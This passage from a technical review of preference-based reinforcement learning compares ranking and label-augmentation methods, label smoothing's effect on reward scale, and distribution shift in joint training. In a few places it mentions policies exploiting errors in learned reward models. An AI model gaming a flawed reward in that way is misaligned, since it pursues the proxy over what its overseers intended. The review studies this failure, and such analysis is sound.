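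Sweep is the clearest exception. With 1,000 answers, the pairwise baseline's success rate rose to 91% while LiRE's stayed at 76%. When Choi and colleagues fitted ten clips from the list at once instead of in separate pairs, success on Sweep rose above 99%, so the ranking itself did not cause the shortfall. The same change cut success on the button task with a wall from 79% to 18%.

Losing variety did little harm in these experiments. A single list built from all 500 answers did better than five shorter ones on both tasks Choi and colleagues checked, reaching 78% on button-press-topdown and 99% on lever-pull. The clips came from the same recordings that the policy later trained on, so even a small random sample was representative.

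LiRE was also robust to random mistakes. Choi and colleagues flipped the teacher's answers with a probability of up to 0.3, and LiRE's success rate fell less than that of the pairwise baseline with the linear function. On lever-pull, LiRE with 30% of its answers flipped still beat that baseline with none flipped. LiRE's advantage did depend on a teacher that could make fine distinctions. When the teacher called a tie for any difference below 25, twice the original threshold, LiRE did about as well as the baseline on button-press-topdown. In a test with human answers, where one of the paper's authors made 200 comparisons for each method, LiRE reached 91% and the baseline 43%.

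Later results on fixed data are mixed. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* tested LiRE against four other existing methods, using 2,000 comparisons. LiRE had the highest average of the five on cheetah tasks and the lowest on walker tasks. On two datasets of human comparisons of a robot hand turning a pen, it scored 4.5 and 14.4, while another method scored above 75 on both. The paper attributes this to LiRE's need for the same clips to appear repeatedly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that LiRE could not build a list from a dataset of independent pairs without further comparisons.

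### Ranking clips that no judge has seen

*Flow to Better* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), another method for fixed data, ranks all the unlabelled trajectories. Zhang and colleagues first trained a model to score complete trajectories, using only 15 comparisons for each locomotion task and 30 for each robot-arm task. The model then scored the unlabelled trajectories, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into blocks from worst to best, 20 by default. Zhang and colleagues call this preference augmentation. Its labels are closer to pseudo-labels than to LiRE's inferred comparisons, because a learned model produces most of the ranking.

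The method uses only pairs from neighbouring blocks. This leaves out pairs within a block, whose order is least certain, and keeps the quality gap between the two trajectories fairly similar from pair to pair. The method then trains a diffusion model on these pairs to turn a worse trajectory into a better one, and a policy learns by imitating the best results.

Across five robot-arm tasks, Flow to Better succeeded 70% of the time, against 37% for the best competing method that learned from comparisons. On locomotion tasks, it scored an average of 85.5 against 79.5. It did worse on narrower datasets, where there is less variety to rank, but still beat the one competing preference method tested there.

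It isn't clear how much of this success comes from the augmentation, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the method without it. The ranking did not have to be very accurate, since the policy succeeded every time on a button-pressing task where the scores had a correlation of only 0.56 with the true returns. The policy never trains on the scores as a reward, so training does not directly favor behavior that exploits their errors.

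### How one wrong answer spreads

A mistake early in a binary search can affect many pairs. Suppose a list contains seven clips, numbered from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and a new clip is better than all of them. The judge first compares it with clip 4 and wrongly calls it worse, so the search stays in the lower half of the list from then on. The judge then correctly prefers the new clip to clip 2 and then clip 3, so it lands between clips 3 and 4.

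LiRE now gets seven pairs from the ranking. Three correctly rank the new clip above clips 1, 2 and 3, but four wrongly rank it below clips 4, 5, 6 and 7, so one wrong answer out of three has produced four wrong pairs out of seven.

A later mistake makes fewer pairs wrong. If the judge gets only the second answer wrong, two pairs are wrong, and if only the third, one pair is wrong. Averaged over the three cases, a third of the pairs are wrong, the same as the share of wrong answers. In this example, inference doesn't raise the average error rate, but it concentrates the errors on particular clips. This may partly explain why LiRE coped with random flips.

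The size of the error also depends on where the new clip belongs. If it belonged between clips 3 and 4, a wrong first answer would move it up only one place, because the later answers would stop it from going further. The largest errors happen with clips that are better or worse than almost everything in the list.

In joint training, a newly improved policy would produce clips that belong at the top of an older list. An early mistake in placing one of them would train the reward model to rate the new behaviour below several older clips, and the many pairs among those older clips would dilute the correct evidence about it. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and nobody appears to have measured it. The mistake is less likely when the improvement is large, because it should be easy to recognise. The greater danger is a judge who consistently misreads an unfamiliar behaviour, such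 as a fast but awkward gait. Choi and colleagues' random flips did not test that kind of mistake.

SeqRank's root comparison handles the same case better. If the judge wrongly rejects a new clip that is better than the current best, only that one pair is wrong. But if the judge wrongly prefers a new clip that is worse than all the earlier ones, SeqRank infers that it also beats every clip the current best has beaten, so every pair between it and the earlier clips is wrong.

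Keeping the ranking recent can limit such errors. SeqRank does this by starting a new chain at each reward model update. Kharyal and colleagues, who use ratings instead of comparisons, select clips from the 50 most recent trajectories and add a new rating class when a trajectory's return falls outside the current range.

### Evidence from joint training

No published work appears to have tested LiRE's ranked list in joint training. Choi and colleagues found that the linear score function improved PEBBLE's performance, but they did not use the list in those runs. The gains on fixed data therefore don't show whether the list would also help when the policy is changing.

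Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank in joint training from the start. They added it to Meta-Reward-Net, a successor to PEBBLE, and used a scripted teacher that made no errors. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Independent pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 10,000 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| Door Open | 10,000 | 78 | 77 | 98 |
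| Drawer Open | 20,000 | 65 | 72 | 90 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 68 | 56 | 88 |
| Window Open | 1,000 | 56 | 66 | 71 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 31 | 31 | 49 |

Root comparison did best on every task, averaging 82% against 66% for independent pairs. It also did best on all five locomotion tasks, where its average return was 29% higher. Almost two-thirds of that gain came from Quadruped walk, where the return rose from 354 to 729.

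Sequential comparison helped on all five locomotion tasks but raised the average success rate on the robot-arm tasks by only about one percentage point. On Sweep Into, it did worse than independent pairs even though it gave the reward model more training pairs, but success varied so much between runs that chance could explain the difference. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the robot-arm results may be weak because the reward model generalises less well from dependent pairs.

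These results show that a method with inferred comparisons can work well in joint training, but not how much the inferred comparisons contributed, because SeqRank also changes which clips the judge sees. Root comparison always includes the best clip so far, which could help even without the inferred comparisons.

SeqRank also did well with human feedback. Five participants each trained a simulated cheetah from scratch with 200 comparisons, and the average reward was 48% higher with root comparison than with independent pairs. Participants also found root comparison less tiring, rating it 3.9 out of 5 against 2.2 for independent pairs, and said it was convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite. On a real robot arm that placed blocks, root comparison raised both the reward model's accuracy, from 76% to 85%, and the policy's success rate, from 34% to 51%.

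Another way to get a ranking is to ask for all of it at once. Few people can hold five clips in mind, but a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can rank several images in one query. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to train on such a ranking. A program can split it into all its pairs and use the Bradley–Terry loss, or it can use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of choices. For the ranking A, B, C, the Plackett–Luce probability is

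e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B) + e^R(C)) × e^R(B) / (e^R(B) + e^R(C))

The first factor is the probability of choosing A from all three, and the second is the probability of choosing B from the remaining two.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared these approaches in joint training. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model from OpenAI, ranked single images of a robot arm by how close the arm was to completing its task. After a period of exploration, the model answered four queries in each of 182 training rounds, using images chosen at random from all the experience collected so far. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

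| Each query | Pairs per query | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Three images, split into pairs | 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Four images, split into pairs | 6 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Five images, split into pairs | 10 | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Three images, Plackett–Luce | – | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Four images, Plackett–Luce | – | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Five images, Plackett–Luce | – | 81 | 54 | 26 |
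| No queries (true reward) | – | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Splitting each ranking of five into pairs gave the reward model ten times as many pairs as single comparisons did, for the same number of queries, but success on Button Press was 7%, compared with 38% for single comparisons. This is the experiments' most striking sign that extra pairs can hurt during joint training, but it is far from conclusive. Single comparisons also failed completely in two of their five runs. Plackett–Luce reached 26% with rankings of the same size, but its advantage over splitting was no longer statistically significant after Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

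The cause is also uncertain. Katkuri and colleagues told the model to give a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle, so some of its choices may have been close to guesses. Splitting the ranking into pairs would then turn each misplaced image into several wrong comparisons. But they did not report how accurate the rankings were. They also did not train policies on a fixed set of rankings, so we can't tell from this result whether rankings of five would have helped offline.

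Longer rankings are not guaranteed to be better in theory, either. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) points out that earlier performance guarantees for ranking feedback do not improve as rankings get longer, and can get worse. According to Katkuri and colleagues, the newer analysis shows that longer rankings help if the items in them are informative.

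Their own smaller experiment on Drawer Open fits this condition. They cut the budget to one ranking of three images per round and trained with Plackett–Luce. With the same number of rankings, the policy succeeded 27% of the time over three runs when the images were random, and 93% of the time when they were chosen to show different stages of the task.

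## Label smoothing and the size of the learned reward

Label smoothing softens a label of 1 to, say, 0.95, leaves ties at 0.5, and adds no comparisons. It mainly changes the difference between the total rewards the model predicts for two clips. The size of that difference doesn't affect held-out accuracy, which depends only on which clip has the higher total, but it may affect the policy.

### The gap that a softer label asks for

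Let d be the gap between two clips' total rewards, R(A) − R(B), and suppose the judge picks A. The slope of the loss with respect to d is P − y. With a hard label of y = 1, this is P − 1, which is negative for any finite gap. Training therefore always pushes the gap wider, though less strongly as it grows. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, give this as their reason for smoothing the labels in SEER, a joint-training method built on PEBBLE.

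With a label of 1 − e, the slope reaches zero when P = 1 − e, and the loss is lowest at

d = ln((1 − e) / e)

For e = 0.05, that is ln 19, or 2.94. Training widens a smaller gap and narrows a larger one:

| Gap | P | Push with label 1 | Push with label 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38, wider | 0.33, wider |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.05, wider | none |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01, wider | 0.04, narrower |
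| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001, wider | 0.049, narrower |

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, rewrite the smoothed loss in a way that makes this easier to see:

L = −log P + e · d

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second adds e to the loss for every unit of gap, so training widens a gap only while doing so reduces the first term by more than e per unit.

### Overfitting and wrong labels

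A network trained on 100 comparisons may soon rank all of them correctly. With hard labels, it can still reduce its loss by widening the reward gaps between winners and losers. To do so, it may use any feature that happens to separate them in that small sample, such as a leg position unrelated to the task. Smoothing removes most of the incentive to widen the gaps. Bai and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when there are very many possible actions, as in robot control.

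An unreliable judge is a different reason to smooth labels. Some labels will be wrong, so the model should never be certain of any of them. A judge who answers at random 10% of the time is wrong 5% of the time, which corresponds to a label of 0.95 instead of 1.

But smoothing applies equally to correct and incorrect labels. Suppose the model correctly places A ahead of B by 4.6 and the judge picks B by mistake. A hard label pushes the model towards B with a strength of 0.99, and a smoothed label is only slightly weaker, at 0.94. Smoothing helps later, if the network is flexible enough to memorise the mistake. The model then still ranks B above A, but the push towards B stops once B is 2.94 ahead, so the error is smaller than with a hard label.

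If the network can't memorise individual labels, labelling mistakes have some of the same effect as smoothing. When the judge errs on 10% of a large group of similar pairs, the average hard label is 0.9, so the best gap is already finite, at 2.20. Smoothing every label with e = 0.05 lowers the average to 0.86 and the gap to 1.82. The ranking is the same in both cases, so smoothing may add little.

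### How a smaller gap could weaken a policy

Suppose the probability that a policy picks the better of two options is the logistic function of their reward gap. It picks the better one 95% of the time at a gap of 2.94 and 99.9% of the time at a gap of 6.9. If a task needs 20 such choices in a row, the policy gets them all right 36% of the time with the smaller gap and 98% with the larger. The reward models that produce these gaps both rank the options correctly, so held-out accuracy would not distinguish them.

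This is close to how soft actor-critic works. Its policy favours actions in proportion to exp(Q/α), where Q is the critic's estimate and α is the temperature, or the weight on randomness. The example above corresponds to α = 1. Lee and colleagues started α at 0.1 in the B-Pref experiments, which makes the policy ten times as sensitive to a given gap.

The gap of 2.94 is for an entire clip, which is only 0.06 per step when spread evenly over 50 steps. If a choice affected the reward of just one step, a policy with α = 0.1 would pick the better action 64% of the time, compared with 80% for a clip gap of 6.9. In practice, an action also affects later rewards, so the difference in Q can be much larger.

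### What can undo the shrinkage

The argument so far assumes that the policy uses the reward at the scale the reward model learned. Several common techniques break that assumption.

Reward normalisation is the most direct way to remove the effect of the learned reward's size. If a program divides the learned rewards by their standard deviation, halving them all has no effect on what the policy receives. Wang and colleagues standardised each reward in their language-model experiments using the mean and variance of the previous 1,000 rewards.

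Automatic entropy tuning, an option in soft actor-critic, does something similar. The algorithm lowers α when the policy is more random than a chosen target and raises it when the policy is less random. If every reward halves, α can halve too, and the policy ends up making the same choices. The adjustment takes time, however, and in joint training the reward model may change again before α settles.

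Bounded outputs limit how much difference smoothing can make, but only if the bound is tight. GRAM scores a response between 0 and 1, as the probability that it beats a reference response. Hard labels pull these scores towards 0 and 1, and smoothing with e = 0.1 pulls them towards 0.1 and 0.9, so the range shrinks by only a fifth. PEBBLE's bound on each step's score is much looser. Two 50-step clips can differ by up to 100, so hard labels can push the gap between them far beyond 2.94.

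A policy that always takes the highest-valued action makes the same choice after all rewards halve, so its behaviour doesn't depend on their scale. For continuous actions, SEER uses TD3, which trains the policy towards the highest-valued action without a temperature. But SEER also pulls the policy towards action probabilities that it calculates as exp(Q), with no adjustable temperature. Smaller rewards would make those probabilities more even, so reward scale still matters for that part of the method.

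None of these corrections can fully undo the shrinkage from smoothing, because smoothing compresses large gaps more than small ones. Suppose three clips have total rewards of 0, 1 and 10 with hard labels, and 0, 1 and 4 with smoothing. After both sets are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the middle clip scores 0.1 with hard labels and 0.25 with smoothing. If the policy is producing clips like the first two, smoothing has made the difference between them easier to learn from. The effect on a policy therefore depends on which clips it is producing, and need not be harmful.

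### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that a reward model can rank everything correctly and still be a poor guide. The paper studies reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs among the outputs that a policy is likely to produce. For a given prompt, this variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs drawn from the policy.

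A language model trained with policy gradients, the usual family of methods, provably improves slowly when reward variance is low. The minimum time to raise the average reward by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power of −1/3. If smoothing shrank every reward in the ratio 6.9 to 2.94 and nothing corrected for it, variance would fall by a factor of 5.5 and this minimum would rise by a factor of about 1.8. The actual slowdown could be larger or smaller, since the result sets only a lower limit on the time.

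Razin and colleagues showed that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the policy improves arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it improves quickly. Progress can be slow with the accurate model because it can rank the policy's likely outputs correctly while giving them all nearly the same reward.

They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing high-quality reward model in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a standard dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between true rewards without changing their ranking. The table shows four of the six and the true reward.

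| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset outputs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, the learned rewards stopped helping sooner, and the true reward sometimes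 fell as the policy exploited their errors.

This experiment supports only part of the argument against smoothing. Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on the same scale before training, so the compressed reward's problem was poor separation of the policy's typical outputs relative to its overall scale, rather than small size alone. Smoothing compresses rewards unevenly, but it would cause the same problem only if it shrank the differences that the policy needed more than it shrank others. Razin and colleagues did not test smoothing. They also kept their reward models frozen throughout, so the experiment does not cover joint training.

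### A clash with pseudo-labels

Smoothing can also interfere with SURF's pseudo-labelling, another augmentation technique. Pseudo-labels have to pass a confidence threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, but smoothing with e = 0.05 pulls the model's fitted probabilities towards 0.95. If most gaps settle near 2.94, few pairs will pass the threshold.

However, gaps can add up. Suppose the judge prefers A to B and B to C, and the model fits a gap of 2.94 to each pair. A is then 5.89 ahead of C, and the model gives A a 99.7% chance of winning. That pair passes a threshold of 0.99 but not one of 0.999. With one more clip in the chain, the first clip would have a 99.98% chance of beating the last, enough for either threshold. The surviving pairs would therefore tend to match very good clips with very bad ones, and these are probably the easiest for the model to rank.

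Inferred comparisons weaken this exception. If the pair A and C joins the dataset with its own smoothed label, the model can no longer fit all three pairs at 0.95. Total loss is lowest when the rewards of neighbouring clips differ by 2.31 and those of A and C differ by 4.62. The model then gives A a 99.0% chance of beating C, which barely passes the lower threshold.

Smoothing the pseudo-labels as well would reverse their effect on confident pairs. When the model predicts 0.99, a label of 0.95 narrows the reward gap, whereas a hard pseudo-label would slightly widen it. That might help limit overconfidence, but it differs from the mechanism SURF tested. Anyone who combines the two techniques would have to choose the threshold again. SURF's threshold tests would be a poor guide because they used a reward model whose confidence meant something different.

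### Gains on fixed data

GRAM is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts which response is better. Wang and colleagues first trained it to write pairs of responses, which requires no preference labels, and then fine-tuned it on preferences with e = 0.1. They tested a 3-billion-parameter version on comparisons from the same source as its training data and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

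| Reward model | Same source | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM without smoothing | 68.4 | 82.1 |
| GRAM with standard smoothing | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| GRAM with its own version of smoothing | 70.6 | 83.6 |

Smoothing helped, by 2.2 and 1.5 percentage points in its better form. The gain was less consistent in a larger model trained without the first stage. Standard smoothing raised that model's RewardBench accuracy from 80.0% to 80.7%, but lowered accuracy on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 80.3% to 79.5%.

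The best smoothing strength also depended on the test. In the larger version of GRAM, accuracy on familiar data peaked at 71.9% with e = 0.01, while RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1% with e = 0.1. Stronger smoothing reduced both, so too much smoothing can hurt a reward model before any policy is involved.

Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, found a larger improvement when they trained a reward model for generated music. They first trained it on about 110,000 comparisons labelled by Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process audio, and then fine-tuned it on human judgments. They smoothed only the machine-made labels. Their setting of 0.2 gives labels of 0.9 and 0.1, which GRAM gets with a setting of 0.1 because the two papers define the number differently.

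| Training | Accuracy on musical quality | Accuracy on following the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| Machine labels, then human labels | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Smoothed machine labels, then human labels | 77.8% | 74.0% |

Without smoothing, the large machine-labelled dataset added little. The model had become overconfident, and its cross-entropy loss on human comparisons could exceed 1.2, whereas guessing 50–50 on every pair would give 0.69. Its accuracy changed much less, as the derivation above would predict if the reward gaps had grown without much change in the rankings.

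Smoothing may not account for all of the improvement. Ma and colleagues trained on the unsmoothed labels until the model converged, after about 14,000 steps, but describe stopping after only 1.5 epochs with smoothing. However, they also report that accuracy with smoothing stayed at roughly 75% between 2,000 and 20,000 steps, while results without it depended more on when training stopped. The test set has 500 pairs, so the last two rows differ by 13 and 15 pairs.

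They avoided the clash with confidence thresholds because a separate model, Qwen3-Omni, supplied the labels. They kept a label only if Qwen3-Omni chose the same piece after they swapped the order. They then used the finished reward model to pick the best of several generated pieces, which depends only on how it ranks them and not on the size of the gaps between their scores.

Wang and colleagues also trained language models with PPO against frozen reward models, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models with a reference system. With a generative reward model that lacked GRAM's first training stage, smoothing raised the policy's win rate from 6.75% to 8.82%, or from 5.80% to 7.94% after correcting for response length. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had improved by only 0.7 points, so accuracy understated the benefit to the policy. They don't report variation between runs.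 Because they standardised the rewards, we also can't tell from this result whether a smaller reward would have limited the policy's improvement.

### Mixed results in joint training

Lee and colleagues tested smoothing in B-Pref as a remedy for wrong labels. They trained PEBBLE on Walker with 500 comparisons from a teacher that flipped 10% of its answers, smoothing the labels to 0.95 and 0.05. The gains over five runs were marginal, and they concluded that smoothing was not effective against corrupted labels.

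The test covered only one task, one kind of mistake and one smoothing strength, which was set for half the teacher's actual error rate. Still, the result makes sense if the random mistakes had already kept the reward model from becoming too confident. It is less relevant to the other purpose of smoothing, preventing overfitting to a small number of correct labels.

SEER's main joint-training experiments address that purpose. Bai and colleagues used an error-free scripted teacher, as few as 100 comparisons, and e = 0.05. SEER beat PEBBLE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net on most tasks, and on the simulated cheetah it reached 96% of the best performance with 100 comparisons.

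But SEER changes policy training as well as the labels. It keeps a second, cautious estimate of each action's long-run reward, based on actions the agent has tried, and discourages the policy from straying too far from the choices this estimate implies. This policy regularisation counters the critic's common error of overrating actions absent from its training data. In a separate test on the cheetah and a four-legged robot, Bai and colleagues found that it improved performance by itself, so SEER's lead over PEBBLE cannot be attributed to smoothing alone.

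The other test varied the strength of smoothing within SEER. Smoothing helped, but too much hurt, and weaker smoothing worked better on harder tasks. The results are given as learning curves, without final numbers. This test is the best evidence that smoothing can improve a policy in joint training, at least when policy regularisation is also present.

The harm from strong smoothing fits the argument that a policy needs large enough reward gaps, particularly on hard tasks. But strong smoothing may simply make the reward model less accurate, as it did for GRAM even on fixed data. To show a reversal, an experiment would need to find a smoothing strength that raised held-out accuracy but lowered true return. SEER's curves show only how the policies performed, so they can't show whether this happened.

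*STAR* (2025), a later method, uses margin regularisation to limit how far training pushes apart the rewards of the preferred and rejected clips, as does the extra term in GRAM's formula. STAR also uses policy regularisation, so its overall results, like SEER's, don't isolate the effect of the change to reward learning.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that label smoothing did not help with errors in Gemini's ratings in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. Their method, ERL-VLM, asks Gemini to rate single clips on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good", and trains the reward model and policy together. They suggest that smoothing assumes a fixed rate of random errors, which is hard to estimate for a vision-language model, especially with several possible ratings.

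Some researchers have replaced the cross-entropy loss with mean absolute error, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. For a comparison, this loss pushes the model toward the judge's answer with a strength of 2P(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives that answer. If P is 1%, the push is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for a hard label under cross-entropy and 0.94 for a smoothed one. Labels to which the model gives a very low probability therefore have little effect on training. This protects the model from a judge's occasional mistakes, but it also slows correction when the model is wrong.

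## What changes when the policy keeps producing new behaviour

In joint training the policy keeps finding new behaviour, so the older comparisons gradually stop resembling what the agent does now. This form of nonstationarity is the first proposed explanation for why augmentation that helps on fixed data might fail in joint training. Christiano and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2017 for their Pong agent's very long volleys. They argued that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximising this part led to bizarre behaviour.

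### A model that ranks early behaviour correctly

Suppose an agent chooses a single number x, such as how far it leans forward, and its true reward is x(4 − x), which peaks at 4 when x = 2 and turns negative when x exceeds 4. Early in training, the agent barely leans, so the clips all have x between 0 and 1, where a larger x always earns more. A linear reward model, r̂(x) = wx with a positive w, therefore ranks every pair of early clips correctly and has 100% held-out accuracy on them. But it rewards the policy for raising x however large x gets. At x = 5 the true reward is −5, lower than for any early clip.

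Augmenting the early clips cannot reveal the peak. A crop of a clip with x = 0.8 still has x = 0.8. An inferred comparison between two early clips will be correct but again favour the larger x. Both kinds of augmentation increase w, so the model becomes more confident without learning anything about x above 1. Label smoothing limits w but leaves it positive. Pseudo-labels can cover newer clips, but this model would label x = 3 as better than x = 2.

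Once the policy reaches 3, a judge who compares 3 with 2 will pick 2, and this new comparison reveals the peak. Collecting such comparisons is the main advantage of joint training, but augmentation may weaken it by mixing a few new comparisons with many old ones.

How much that matters depends on the reward model. A flexible network can fit old and new comparisons together by learning a curve that rises and then falls, but a linear model has only one slope, w. Suppose nine rounds of comparisons cover x from 0 to 1 and a tenth covers x from 2 to 3, with clips spread evenly over each range. The larger x wins every pair in the first nine rounds and loses every pair in the tenth. The sign of the best-fitting slope matches the majority of the weighted comparisons, so w stays positive until the newest round has more than half the weight.

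### How much of the training data is new

If the judge labelled each pair separately, the latest round supplies 10% of the pairs after ten rounds of equal size. Cropping every pair 20 times multiplies the number of pairs from each round by 20, so the latest round's share stays at 10%.

Joining the clips from all ten rounds into one ranked list gives 10n clips and about 50n² pairs, where n is the number of clips per round. Only about n²/2 of these pairs contain two clips from the latest round, and another 9n² match a clip from the latest round with an older one.

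| Training pairs after ten equal rounds | Two new clips | One new clip | No new clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, with or without equal cropping | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| One ranked list of all clips | 1% | 18% | 81% |

So 19% of the pairs in the list include the latest round, rather than 10%, but in the example the mixed pairs don't help to find the peak. Every clip with x between 2 and 3 earns at least 3, and every clip with x between 0 and 1 earns at most 3, so the larger x wins the mixed pairs too. The share of pairs that favour a larger x rises from 90% to 99%. The mixed pairs correctly teach the model that the new behaviour beats the old, but the policy now needs to choose between x = 2 and x = 3.

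Counting pairs overstates how much old pairs dilute new ones when the model is flexible, because a pair that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence has little effect on training. If the model is 99% confident in each ranking, one new pair that it gets wrong has as much effect as 99 old pairs that it gets right. A network that can distinguish new clips from old ones can therefore correct the error. Dilution does the most harm when the network is too simple to distinguish them or when training stops too soon.

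As published, LiRE and SeqRank avoid the 1% case because they regularly start new lists or chains. But LiRE worked better with a single long list on fixed data, and someone who applied that result to joint training would choose the design that dilutes new behaviour most.

### The formal version of the problem

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the same problem for language models. Let π¹ be the model that wrote the responses in the comparisons, and πⁱ the policy after some training. Let θ° be the reward model parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from π¹, and θ* those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from πⁱ. Then by definition

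Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

where Lᵢ is the loss on pairs from the current policy. The two sides are generally equal only at the first training step, before the policy has moved.

In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change but the rule for labelling them stays the same. It would do much less harm if some setting of the reward model reproduced the judge's preferences exactly, because that setting would be best for both old and new responses. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no setting does, so the model is misspecified, like a straight line fitted to a curve. More comparisons from π¹ then bring the estimate closer to θ°, but even an unlimited number would not bring it to θ*. Augmentation that only reuses old responses has the same limit.

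Their remedy is importance weighting, which makes each old comparison count according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. For a winning response a and a losing response b, the weight is

w = [πⁱ(a) · πⁱ(b)] / [π¹(a) · π¹(b)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write a and twice as likely to write b, the comparison between a and b gets a weight of six. With these weights, the loss on old pairs equals, on average, the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy, and no new labels are needed.

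Weighting works only where old and new behaviour overlap. In the leaning example, no weighting of clips with x below 1 could reveal a peak at 2. A language model technically meets this condition because it gives every possible response some probability, but a finite dataset may contain very few responses that the new policy is likely to write. The guarantee's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks, at best, with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight rises from 1 to 10, keeping the same bound can take 100 times as many comparisons.

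In a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of only four hidden units, ordinary training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Retraining the reward model on the same comparisons, but with importance weights, brought the policy close to the best possible reward in three stages.

The language-model experiments used a large reward model in place of a human judge. The table gives the percentage of responses that this model rated above a reference response. The second method, RLP-SPG, is a form of pseudo-labelling. It samples ten responses to a prompt from the current policy, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group.

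| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chatbot, Pythia 1B | Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model (PPO) | 62.9 | 80.5 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| Retrained on pseudo-labels (RLP-SPG) | 57.1 | 72.8 | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| Retrained twice with importance weights | 73.6 | 89.6 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

Importance weighting beat the fixed reward model every time, but pseudo-labelling did worse than the fixed model in three of four cases. So augmentation that covers the policy's new behaviour can still fail, possibly because the most common answer is not always the best one. However, only the first column averages several runs, and RLP-SPG's results varied widely between those runs. Ackermann and colleagues also wrote their own version of RLP-SPG because they found no public code.

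The weights themselves probably did not produce the gains, because they barely changed the reward model's loss. Raw importance weights vary enormously for long responses, so the experiments capped them at 10 and then raised them to the power of 0.001. This made the largest possible weight about 1.002. Weights could fall somewhat further below 1, but even a pair that the current policy was 10²⁰ times less likely to produce would get a weight of about 0.955.

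The method also changed the penalty that stops the policy from drifting too far. This penalty normally measures distance from the original model, but here it measured distance from the policy at the last retraining, which lets the policy move further. In single runs on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The complete method reached 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. None of the ablations retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the remaining gain could come from retraining itself. An exponent 30 times larger did not help.

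*rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for mathematical reasoning, offers some separate support. It also weights the data in its reward model updates, and simply giving the policy more updates did not match the result. This evidence is indirect because the method learns from expert solutions rather than comparisons.

### Asking about what the agent does now

Another way to deal with the shift is to ask the judge about more relevant clips. Hu and colleagues found that the usual ways of choosing queries often pick behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, a problem they call query–policy misalignment. A clip may be very informative about the reward model as a whole without helping with the policy's next decision.

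They first showed this on a flat map where an agent had to walk from one corner to the other, with eight comparisons in total. Picking clips on which the reward models disagreed led to questions about places the agent no longer visited, and picking recent clips worked better. On two walking tasks and the simulated cheetah, they then measured how likely the current policy was to take the actions in each queried clip. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's queries. Switching PEBBLE to recent clips, with no other change, raised it and considerably improved the policy.

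Their full method, QPA, makes two main changes:

- **Near-on-policy queries:** the judge compares random clips from the most recent trajectories, usually the last 10, where PEBBLE chose from the last 100.
- **Hybrid replay:** half of the experience in each critic update comes from those recent trajectories, and half from everything stored.

An error bound explains why the two belong together. If the learned reward is off by ε on average over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and the critic's own fitting error there is α, then the error in estimated value is at most

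ε / (1 − γ) + α

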